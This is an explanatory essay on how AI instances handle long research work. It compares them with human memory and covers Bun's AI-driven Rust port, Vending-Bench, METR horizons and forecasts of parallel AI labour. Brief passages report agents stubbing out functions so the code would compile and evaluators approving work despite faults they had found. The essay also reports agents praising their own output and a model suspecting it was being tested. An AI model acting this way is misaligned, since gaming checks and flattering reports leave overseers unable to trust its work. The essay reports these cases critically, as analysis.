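Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Before translating any of it, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how Zig patterns should look in Rust. A workflow then produced a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to try the process on three files and then run it on all 1,448. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections.

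According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft of the rewrite took about two days, and none of it worked. Further workflows went through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

This project was almost ideal for short-lived instances because it had three aids that a researcher starting on an open problem lacks. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the two documents recorded the shared decisions, and the test suite, with about a million checks, showed what work remained. An instance could therefore translate one file without knowing what anyone had done the day before.

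Sumner used separate contexts for code review as well as to save space. A reviewer saw only the code change, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled without errors but would release memory while another component was still using it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical. Even so, its early evaluators found real faults and then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway.

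A fresh instance may therefore be useful for checking work even when the original instance has plenty of context left. But neither account compares reviewers who see the original's reasoning with reviewers who don't, so some of the benefit could come from the instruction to look for faults.

The agents also had human help during the 11 days. Sumner read their output for most of that time and changed the workflows when they went wrong. At one point, agents tried to get the code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

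The port cost about $165,000 at list prices. The instances wrote 690 million tokens and reread 72 billion from the cache, or 104 for every token they wrote. In Belcak and colleagues' tests of Opus 4.5 with full history, the ratio was about 95. Dividing the work among many contexts evidently didn't remove the need to reread, perhaps because each instance still made many tool calls.

Sumner reports that Claude Code has included the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation. Bun's team has fixed all 19 known regressions.

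### What would have happened otherwise

People rarely repeat a $165,000 project with a different harness. Anthropic did run a comparison on a smaller job, building a program for making simple video games. Opus 4.5 worked on it once alone and once in a harness with a planner and an evaluator. The game from the solo run didn't respond to the controls, while the one from the harness run was playable.

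However, the harness cost more than 20 times as much, and its planner expanded the request into 16 features. With one run of each kind and such different budgets, the comparison supports using a planner and an evaluator but can't show that shorter contexts helped.

It is hard to tell from comparisons between models how much they have improved at long work, because other things changed too. Carlini has given the compiler project to every Opus model in the Claude 4 series. The earliest could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real projects, and Opus 4.6 compiled Linux. But the models also got better at programming in general, and Carlini kept improving the tests. Cursor changed both its model and its harness during the same series of experiments.

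Developers also have more reason to publish a working browser than an abandoned one. Prabaker and Wilson observe that demonstrations of long runs usually don't show the harness. Lin and Sumner are unusually open about their false starts, which makes their accounts more useful than most. Still, five successful projects are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

### A simulated year of business

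Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives every model the same long job. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles failed deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end.

GPT-6 Astra leads the September results in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 (cited by Epoch AI).

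Drift isn't the only possible explanation for that gap, because a model that trades at the same mediocre level all year can end with as much money as one that starts well and then collapses. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had come only 12th. The model remembered the paper about the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of it. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. None of this sounds like a failure of memory during the run.

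The final scores also can't show whether failures begin when the context fills up. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming, and 60 to 100 million tokens of output per run. If these figures are right, a model writes enough to fill its context at least 870 times. If that output were spread evenly over the simulated year, the context would first fill within half a simulated day, and nearly all later successes and failures would occur with a full or recently trimmed context. A better test would run the same model with several context limits and compare its daily earnings.

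If the summary is correct, though, Astra multiplied its starting money by 31 with about a fifteenth of its normal context window. A business like this may suit a short context, since the current stock, prices and unpaid orders fit into a few notes.

### What METR's time horizon measures

People often cite METR's time horizon as the length of time for which a model can work. METR actually records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

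P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon (the length at which half of all attempts succeed) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes this from how long the agent runs, attributing the horizon mostly to the quality of the model and the running time mostly to the harness.

The latest usable value on METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour figure therefore reflects a shortage of long tasks in the test, not a context window limit. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust, and the chart had no newer value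 at the start of September.

Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours. At 100 tokens per second, one instance might finish it in an hour after writing 360,000 tokens. Another might work for all 16 hours and write 5.8 million, enough to fill a million-token window almost six times. Both successes would count the same. If the instances failed, you couldn't tell from the horizon whether they had lost track of their earlier work or had never been able to do the task.

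A long project doesn't require an instance that can complete equally long tasks. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. The project divided into thousands of short tasks with tests, so none of his instances had to do a 6,000-hour task in one piece.

### How long research runs last

One of Martin's experiments comes closer to research. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge, entrants try to train the best small language model they can in under ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Martin had Opus 4.7 and a stronger Claude model make 20 rounds of improvements, with a verifier in a separate context judging each result. He reports that the stronger model did well but gives no scores.

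If each round involved one training run, the training took at most 200 minutes in total. The agent could also measure whether each attempt was better than the last, so it could safely forget most of its failed ideas. Someone trying to prove a new theorem may get no such signal for weeks.

The length of a mathematical run is also hard to judge from its result. A finished proof looks the same whether one instance worked on it for a day or a thousand instances each tried for a few minutes and one succeeded. Readers could tell these apart only if the developer published the running time and number of contexts for every attempt, including the failed ones.

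## How human researchers keep a line of thought going for years

The mathematician Andrew Wiles began working seriously on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and had a complete proof in September 1994. If he thought about it for 2,000 hours a year at the pace of ordinary speech, about 150 words a minute, his thinking would come to roughly 190 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 190 times. Psychologists estimate that a person can keep only about four things in mind at once, so people can pursue one problem for years with a far smaller working memory than any current language model has.

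### Seven items, or four

Short-term memory keeps a phone number in mind between reading it and dialling it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed evidence that people can repeat back about seven items from a list, but he suspected that the recurrence of seven in his evidence was a coincidence. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, thinks Miller meant the number mostly as a rhetorical device. Miller was mainly interested in how people remember more by grouping items into larger units, which he called chunks.

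Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person has in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are four chunks instead of twelve separate items to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Grouping is also why the older estimate was too high. In an ordinary memory test, people silently repeat and combine items, so the number they recall overstates how many separate items they held in mind. Cowan therefore looked for experiments that make this difficult. Some show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to group them. Others have people keep repeating one word while they take in a list. In counting tasks, people become markedly slower and less accurate beyond about four objects. Across these methods, the limit was three to five chunks, with an average of about four.

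He left out tasks in which people have to keep updating what they hold in mind, such as comparing each new item with the one three places back. Updating seems to take up room, and such tasks are hard even with three items to track. Someone working through a proof is updating all the time, so they may have room for fewer than four things.

The limit on short-term memory is not strictly constant. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan found that people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs they had learned beforehand, so learning the pairs doubled the number of words they could recall. But *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes a wider set of experiments in which recall fell as the number of words rose, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The best-fitting model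 allowed for some chunks breaking apart and others being stored in long-term memory. Cowan lists seven competing views, including that no separate short-term store exists. Whether the limit is three chunks or seven makes little difference to the puzzle, since both are tiny compared with eight years of mathematical work.

### What a chess master remembers

The best-known evidence that expertise makes chunks larger comes from Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*. They gave a master, a strong amateur (Class A) and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then had each player rebuild it from memory on an empty board. The positions came from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces in middle-game positions and 12 to 15 in end-game positions.

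| Player | Pieces correct, middle game | Pieces correct, end game | Chunks recalled, middle game | Pieces in the first chunk, middle game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Class A | 8 | 7 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

When the researchers placed the same pieces on the board at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master remembered more of the real positions because he had seen similar arrangements before, not simply because he had a better memory.

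Chase and Simon timed the players to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players placed related pieces, such as a row of pawns defending one another, in quick succession, and usually paused for more than two seconds before starting an unrelated group. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were one of three familiar patterns: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of one colour.

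The master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones, which the researchers had not expected. If everyone has the same number of slots, only the size of his chunks should have differed. He may have linked chunks into larger structures, or filled in some pieces from his knowledge of how such positions usually look. The experiment had only one player at each level, too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

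Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and that the label lets the person fetch the chunk's contents from long-term memory within a fraction of a second. This matters more for long research than the exact chunk counts, because four labels can give access to a great deal if the person has already learned what they refer to. Hambrick (1998) cites an estimate that chess masters know as many as 100,000 configurations of pieces.

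This knowledge also affects which moves players consider. In earlier research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but started with better ones. A mathematician who recognises a type of problem can presumably skip many bad approaches in the same way, and so has less to keep track of.

### Working from long-term memory

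Chunks explain how an expert takes in a familiar position at a glance, but they explain less well how the expert retains something new. On Chase and Simon's theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds and short-term memory holds about seven chunks, so a second task should displace whatever the first one left there. But Gobet (2000) recounts in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* that when the psychologist Neil Charness gave chess players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, their recall hardly suffered. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. The percentage they recalled fell with each extra board, but experts still remembered more pieces than the original theory predicted.

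In 1995, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts use part of their long-term memory as working memory. When experts finish a step, they store the result in long-term memory within seconds and keep only a cue for it in short-term memory. They can therefore work on something else and retrieve the result when it becomes relevant.

Some of Ericsson and Kintsch's best evidence comes from people who trained themselves to remember digits. One of them, known as SF, began with an ordinary span of about seven digits and after many months of practice could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. He assigned each group to a place in a hierarchy he had learned beforehand. To recall the list, he went through the places in order,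 using each as a cue for the group stored there. Ericsson and Kintsch call such a set of cues a retrieval structure.

They extended the idea to waiters who remember orders without writing them down, doctors, people who calculate in their heads, chess masters who play without seeing the board, and ordinary readers. To understand a paragraph, a reader needs access to what earlier ones established, which is far more than four chunks.

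Gobet accepts that most experts can get information into and out of long-term memory quickly, but he objects that Ericsson and Kintsch use one term for quite different things. SF's hierarchy took months to build and then stayed fixed, whereas a reader builds a new structure for each text within seconds. Chess also fits the theory badly. A master who memorizes 25 pieces in five seconds has 0.2 seconds for each, while the experts in the other fields had at least a second per item. And if masters already had a place in memory for every square, they should do well on random positions too. But with up to ten seconds to look, they place only about 5.5 of 25 pieces correctly, and even after a full minute they place no more than 70%.

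Gobet co-authored a rival theory, but the results with random positions are strong evidence against a general filing system for chess. He argues that people develop such systems only when they deliberately train their memory. Few scientists do that, so a researcher's ability to resume last month's argument probably depends mostly on knowing the field well, and would be much weaker outside it. Even SF's training with digits didn't carry over to other material.

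### What Darwin and Faraday wrote down

Memory experiments last minutes or, when they train people on one simple task, months at most. The best evidence about work that lasts years is the papers that scientists left behind.

Charles Darwin opened his first notebook on the transformation of species in July 1837. He read Malthus on population in September 1838, which gave him the main idea of natural selection, and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The psychologist Howard Gruber, who reconstructed Darwin's thinking from the notebooks, found that it developed gradually, through several discarded theories, rather than in a single moment of insight. Darwin used the notebooks to keep facts, questions, references and half-formed arguments. He later kept 30 to 40 labelled portfolios of notes and wrote his own index at the back of many of the books he read.

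In his autobiography, Darwin calls his memory extensive but hazy. He would vaguely remember having seen something against the conclusion he was drawing, and after a while he could usually remember where to look it up. This is close to Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, except that a cabinet of papers replaced some of the long-term memory.

Darwin also made it a rule to write down at once any fact or thought that went against his results, because he had found that these slipped from memory much more easily than favourable ones. Models' summaries have a similar weakness, which Li and colleagues' training barely reduced.

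The physicist Michael Faraday kept a laboratory diary for about four decades and complained of a failing memory for much of that time. The diary has more than 16,000 numbered paragraphs, so he could refer to an earlier observation by its number instead of repeating it. The psychologist Ryan Tweney has studied how Faraday used his records and indexes to find earlier results.

Faraday recorded failures as well. In 1849 he looked for a link between gravity and electricity, found none, and wrote that the result had not shaken his belief that a link existed. He tried again ten years later. The diary could tell him exactly what he had done in 1849, but the conviction that the question deserved another attempt was something he had carried with him. (He found no link the second time either, so such convictions can also waste a researcher's time.)

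### An abandoned approach to Fermat

Wiles's work is the clearest example of a dead end that became useful years later. Around 1991 he gave up an approach based on Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, and turned to a newer method by Kolyvagin and Flach. He announced a proof in June 1993. While checking the manuscript, his colleague Nick Katz asked about a step that turned out to contain a gap, in the part that used the newer method.

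Wiles spent a year trying to repair the proof, much of it with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, while working out exactly why the newer method failed, he saw that the cause of the failure was what he had needed to make his abandoned approach work. He and Taylor then completed the proof.

At the time of the breakthrough, nothing in Wiles's current work required Iwasawa theory, and he had not used it for about three years. An AI instance that compacts its context would have had trouble in the same proof search, because a summary could reasonably have left the theory out and nothing would have prompted the instance to search a log for it.

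In interviews, Wiles describes carrying the problem in his head nearly all the time he was awake. He also covered a lot of paper with calculations. The interviews don't show how much he relied on old papers when the earlier approach came back to him, so his case is weaker evidence about memory than Darwin's.

People studied these three men's methods because the men succeeded. Many other careful note-takers presumably failed, so we can't tell from these cases how much the notes improved the chances of success.

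### Stopping and starting again

People also lose their place when they stop. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded work sessions by 86 programmers and surveyed 414 more. Programmers typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. When interrupted during an edit, they resumed within a minute only about 10% of the time. They usually looked through several parts of the program first to work out what they had been doing. Some deliberately left an error in the code so that the compiler would stop where they needed to continue.

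At 100 tokens per second, an instance could write 60,000 to 90,000 tokens in those 10 to 15 minutes, about as many as each of Carlini's instances wrote in a whole session on the C compiler. An instance can also read a handoff note in seconds, so humans don't restart faster. But looking through the code helps a programmer remember things they already know, while a new instance has only what is in the text.

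Setting a problem aside and returning to it later, which psychologists call "incubation", can also help. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a person who took a break would outperform a person who worked straight through about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks made no difference. A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, used 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks and found a slightly larger effect of 0.39 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.53), which corresponds to about 61%.

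Sio and Ormerod found that a break helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they did something demanding during the break. Breaks also helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as thinking of new uses for an object, than with puzzles that have a single solution. The later analysis found that the effect also depended on whether the task contained misleading cues.

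One common explanation for incubation is that people get stuck on a bad approach and become less fixed on it during a break. If so, incubation resembles clearing an instance's context after the instance has begun to repeat its mistakes. But after a break, a person still remembers the problem and most of what they learned about it, whereas clearing a context removes useful material too. Most incubation experiments also used short puzzles and brief breaks, so they are only weak evidence about the effects of setting a theorem aside for months.

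### How a researcher differs from an instance

The instance can have a million tokens of exact text in context, while a person can hold about four chunks in working memory. Models use long contexts unevenly, but the instance still has far more raw capacity than a mathematician, who could not keep the wording of 50 pages in mind.

The comparison is less one-sided once it includes what each chunk gives access to. Models have something like chunks for what they learned in training. "Iwasawa theory" takes only a few tokens, and a model that has read the literature can use a body of results from it. But a lemma that the instance proved yesterday has to be in context in full, along with the conditions under which it holds. A researcher who has worked with the same lemma for a month can treat it as a single chunk.

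How much room this takes depends on the project. If an instance needed 300 of its own results and each took 200 tokens to state, they would fill 60,000 tokens, or 6% of a million-token window. For many projects, then, fitting the results in the window is easier than knowing which of them matters at a given step, or noticing that a new idea resembles one that failed two weeks ago. People gradually develop this kind of recognition by doing the work, much as chess masters do over years of games. Developers have not yet found a way to produce it reliably for a single project through continual learning in a model's weights.

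Outside notes bring an AI instance closer to a human researcher. It can write more than Faraday did, far faster, and search all of it by meaning. But it lacks the hazy memory of having seen something relevant that let Darwin know when to search. A harness could imitate this by comparing every new approach with the notes before the instance pursues it. That would catch close repetitions, such as a second attempt at the same lock in the payment program. It would probably not have connected Kolyvagin and Flach's method with Iwasawa theory, because the link between them was what Wiles had to discover.

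Colleagues help people in two ways that additional instances only partly match. Katz found a gap that Wiles had missed, and a reviewing instance with a fresh context can also find gaps that the first instance missed. But instances of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to share more blind spots than two mathematicians with different training. Colleagues also remember what they learn. Taylor could build on years of his own work in number theory and kept what he learned from week to week, whereas a second instance retains no more between contexts than the first.

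Human knowledge also survives the loss of the person who had it. Wiles learned from other mathematicians both the 1950s conjecture he relied on and the 1986 proof that linked it to Fermat's theorem. People can therefore continue one another's work through writing alone, as successive instances do. However, each person needs years of study before the writing is of much use, while a new instance already has that general education in its weights and lacks only what the project has added.

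People can pursue a line of thought for years with a working memory of about four chunks because their long-term memory keeps changing as they work. New results become easy to recall, and old failures can still come to mind when they are relevant. Notes and colleagues extend this memory, but Darwin's portfolios were useful largely because he half-remembered what was in them. A larger context window gives an AI instance more text to work from, but it doesn't provide that partial memory. Until models can learn from a project as they go, they will have to rely on their notes more than Darwin did.

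## What the limits imply for dividing AI research labour

Forecasts of AI-driven research usually convert a stock of computing power into a number of automated researchers. The same computing power could instead run fewer copies that each think faster or stay on one problem for longer. If memory limits make long thinking less productive, that may favour running many short-lived copies, but the best choice also depends on how much extra copies add to research. Forecasters try to express this as a single number.

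### Speed, numbers and short lives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. Bostrom expects speed to help most with long series of steps that must happen in order, and a collective to do best on problems that divide into separate parts.

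Current models have some advantage in both speed and numbers. At 100 tokens per second, an instance writes about 30 times as fast as a person speaks, and a company can run thousands of instances at once.

The economist Robin Hanson considers short-lived copies in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by ems, or computer emulations of human brains. He expects ems to often use "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire. A spur starts with everything the original knows, so nobody has to explain the background. It also starts rested and stops before it needs sleep, so its employer pays only for working time. A spur can also look at secret material and report only a short answer, and its memory of the secret is lost when it ends.

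Like a spur, a subagent runs briefly and returns a short report. But a spur starts with a human's long-term memory, including the half-remembered failures that researchers draw on for years, whereas a subagent usually starts with a page of instructions. A closer equivalent to a spur would be a copy of an instance's whole context, with several such copies continuing from the same point. Storing the shared part takes fairly little memory. In the earlier 80-layer example, a context of 200,000 tokens takes up 66 GB, and twenty copies can share that one cache. However, each copy also inherits the errors and clutter in the context, much as a spur copied from a tired em would start out tired.

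### The parallelisation penalty

Many forecasts assume that extra researchers help less and less. With N copies that each work at speed s, a common formula is

effective labour = N^λ × s

where λ is below 1. Doubling the speed doubles effective labour, but at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many copies to do the same. Copies duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results, and spend time coordinating. Forecasters call this the parallelisation penalty, and often use the term for λ itself, so confusingly a lower "penalty" is a harsher one.

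*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses λ = 0.75 for the economy as a whole. Its model gives the long-run growth rate of technology as

growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / β

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With research effort growing at 4% a year and β at 2.4, technology grows at 1.25% a year, the rate the model takes as its historical baseline. But λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6 also give 1.25%. Past growth is therefore a poor guide to λ, even though the choice matters a lot for a sudden increase in researchers. A hundredfold increase raises effective labour 32-fold at λ = 0.75 and only tenfold at λ = 0.5.

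The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It replaced the group's earlier models and puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than those models did. Its default exponent for programming labour is about 0.5, with a separate exponent of 0.65 for the computing power spent on experiments. Some forecasters use a labour exponent as low as 0.4, apparently based on studies of software, but regard that as harsh. At 0.4, having fifty times as many workers helps about as much as making the existing ones five times faster.

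Tom Davidson's influential 2023 model of AI progress uses a default parallelization exponent of 0.7. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tests an exponent of 0.1, at which doubling the number of researchers adds only 7% to effective labour. This delays full automation by about five years from 2040 under Davidson's best-guess settings, and by two years from 2027 under his aggressive ones. However, his model appears to apply the exponent to research output as a whole. If so, it treats researchers who work twice as fast like twice as many researchers, and can't show whether a few fast copies are better than many slow ones.

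None of these values comes from running the same research project with different numbers of AI agents. There may be no single value, because the benefit of extra copies depends on the task. If 100 instances each have an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, together they have a 63% chance, so extra copies help almost in proportion at first. They hardly help with a chain of dependent steps, and dividing the work made the results worse on the Minecraft tasks that Kim and colleagues tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce might do the easily divided tasks first, which would make λ fall over time.

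### How many copies make up for a restart

Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ = 0.5 and that restarting from notes costs each line of work 5% of its speed. To keep effective labour the same, N has to grow by a factor of

(1 / 0.95)^(1/0.5) = 1.11

so 11% more copies make up for the loss. If restarts cost half of the speed, it takes four times as many. The table repeats this for the other values.

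| λ | Used by | Extra copies if restarts cost 5% of speed | Copies needed if restarts cost half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Harsher forecasts | 14% | 5.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Project | 11% | 4 times as many |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | 8% | 2.7 times as many |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 7% | 2.5 times as many |

How much work a restart wastes depends mostly on what the next instance has to rediscover. An instance that writes a 2,000-token note after every 100,000 tokens of work spends 2% of its writing on notes. If its successor then repeats 10,000 tokens of earlier work, the total loss is about 12%, and making up for that loss at λ = 0.5 takes 28% more copies.

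With a fixed amount of computing power, running faster copies means running fewer of them. If a copy's use of computing power is proportional to its speed, making every copy four times as fast leaves room for only a quarter as many. At λ = 0.5, effective labour still doubles, because it is proportional to speed but only to the square root of the number of copies. The penalty therefore favours a few fast copies when the computing power each one needs rises in proportion to its speed. At λ = 0.5, the advantage disappears only when making a copy four times as fast takes sixteen times the computing power.

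A 12% restart loss does not change this choice either. It slows every line of work equally, so effective labour falls by 12% whether there are ten lines or ten thousand, and the ranking of arrangements stays the same. Memory limits do shorten the useful life of an instance, but its successors can continue the same line of work, so shorter lives are not in themselves a reason to run more instances in parallel.

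### Losses that grow along the line

Memory limits could change the ranking if a line of work gets less productive the longer it goes on. That could happen when each summary omits more of the early work, or when an agent drifts from the original goal.

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of tokens to use and can either double the length of every line or run twice as many lines. At λ = 0.5, running twice as many lines gives 1.41 times the progress. Doubling the length is better if the second half of each line adds more than 41% of what the first half did. With a constant restart loss, the second half adds as much as the first, so doubling the length doubles the progress.

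Suppose, as a harsher case, that each context window of work yields 10% less progress than the one before. Extending a line of research from 8 windows to 16 is worthwhile, but extending it from 9 to 18 is not. The best length is about 12 windows, or 33 hours of continuous writing at 100 tokens per second with a million-token window. If the decline is only 2% per window, the best length is about 62 windows, or a week.

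With these invented figures, the best arrangement has a dozen instances working in succession on each line of research, even when productivity falls by a tenth with every restart. Independent instances that each fill one context window and stop would be best only if productivity fell much faster. The calculation also assumes that a shorter line of research is of some use by itself, but a partial proof often isn't.

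One real measurement shows steeply falling returns. METR (2026) finds that agents currently do better than people on small research budgets and worse on large ones. It tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

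This isn't enough to conclude that agents should do many short runs. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and an agent that has run out of ideas plateaus in the same way as one that has lost track of its work. If the agent ran out of ideas, new copies would mostly find the same easy improvements again, so neither longer runs nor more of them would help much.

### Memory in the forecasting models

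Current forecasting models barely represent any of this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a series of models in which AI speeds up AI research. In their calibration, they measure AI labour as

effective researchers = K × C^γ

where K is the computing power spent on running models for research, and C is the models' capability. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, with C defined so that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, is worth 16% to 35% more computing power.

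The formula has no term for memory, context length or the duration of a run, so one instance that works for ten hours counts the same as ten instances that each work for an hour. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including human labour, data and computing power for experiments, but not memory. They come closest when they mention that AI research might lead to methods for updating a model's weights while it is in use, which could turn narrow progress into broader progress.

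Memory can still affect their results indirectly. A model that keeps track of a project for longer may score higher on capability, and a cheaper way of serving long contexts would raise what an appendix calls inference efficiency. The main calibration estimates how much research productivity rises with each extra point of capability. Progress would keep accelerating by itself if the rise were above about 15% per point, and their rough estimate for recent models is at most 9%. Better memory could increase the gain per point, but the estimate can't separate its effect from that of better programming. In July, two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose".

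*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Efficiency gains let the same hardware run more automated researchers, much like population growth. Capability gains increase what those researchers can do, but not their number. Neither is enough alone to sustain an acceleration, because without capability gains the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress, and without efficiency gains the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

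Memory would count towards both efficiency and capability. Resetting the context is an efficiency gain, because the computing power it saves can run more copies. Being able to connect today's problem with an approach abandoned three weeks ago is a capability. A forecast that includes only the efficiency gain would overstate what many short-lived instances can do.

The AI Futures Model includes memory mainly through time horizons, since an agent that loses its place will fail more long tasks. It has a separate factor for research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, which extra copies don't increase. In the model, taste comes from training, and unlike a human researcher, an instance doesn't gain more of it during a project.

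METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) distinguishes total labour from the same labour after diminishing returns. In its sensitivity analysis, the forecast date depends most on how fast automation proceeds and how quickly software improvements get harder to find, while the other parameters have modest effects. A good estimate of λ may therefore matter more to a developer deciding how to use its agents than to a forecaster.

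### A ceiling on useful copies

Under the formula N^λ × s, enough copies can make up for any loss of speed. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes a limit on how much research effort people or machines can usefully combine at any given time. Effective research input is then the smaller of the available effort and this limit.

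If a project can use only 200 copies, a developer already running 100 can double that number but not quadruple it. The developer could make up for the 5% restart loss in the illustration but not for the 50% loss.

Trammell calls whatever raises this limit "parallelisation technology", and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion in research stand. If it improves more slowly, the explosion will be slower, and if it improves only just fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, there may be no explosion. External memory also seems to be a parallelisation technology, since shared notes let instances avoid repeating one another's work. Better notes could therefore help parallel work as well as long successive work, which makes it even harder to predict which of the two memory limits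 favour.

### Further reasons for parallel work

Cheap copies could help justify using many short-lived instances, which the limit on each one's context does not justify by itself. Belcak and colleagues found that the cost per token fell by a factor of 3.6 for GLM 5.2 when they cut the context window from 256,000 tokens to 16,000. If a developer spent the whole saving on more copies, effective labour would rise 1.9-fold at λ = 0.5, which outweighs any restart loss below about 47%. Copies are also easy to add because, as Trammell points out, new instances can start with identical contexts and share code and experiment logs.

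But the saving comes from short contexts, which instances that work one after another have too. With DeepSeek's newest design, filling a million-token window takes only about 12% more computation than it would if computation per token stayed constant. By the same calculation, the saving would then outweigh a restart loss of at most 5.5%. Copies of one model are also likely to repeat each other's ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make AI teams more varied in future.

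Limits on serial speed give a better reason to divide work among instances. A chip can produce tokens for one conversation only so fast, and once an instance runs at that speed, any further computing power has to go into more copies. Experiments impose another limit. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one day of thinking and two days of training a model. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten the project from 30 days to 20. If five of the rounds don't depend on one another, running them at the same time would shorten it to 18 days without any increase in thinking speed.

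This reason would apply equally to instances with perfect memory. A company with enough chips for 10,000 instances will run many of them in parallel because it can't combine them into one instance that thinks 10,000 times as fast. Memory limits may slightly weaken the argument, since some models generate tokens faster when their contexts are short.

Only one of these reasons, large handoff losses, comes from memory itself. If notes can't carry what matters to the next instance, work passed through many instances may achieve little, and many independent attempts that each fit in one context could be better. This seems most plausible for problems with short solutions that are hard to find, such as a proof that depends on one clever construction. An instance that fails can stop without handing off its work.

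But a large loss at each handoff is also a reason to let each instance work for longer, so that there are fewer handoffs. Parallel work has handoffs as well. If an instance can't explain its results to a successor, it will probably have trouble explaining them to an orchestrator that also has to read reports from other instances. Independent attempts avoid handoffs only when one of them solves the whole problem. If a theorem needs five context windows' worth of lemmas, each depending on the last, a thousand instances that all start from the beginning will each produce only the first part of the proof.

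### What Anthropic's agent count leaves out

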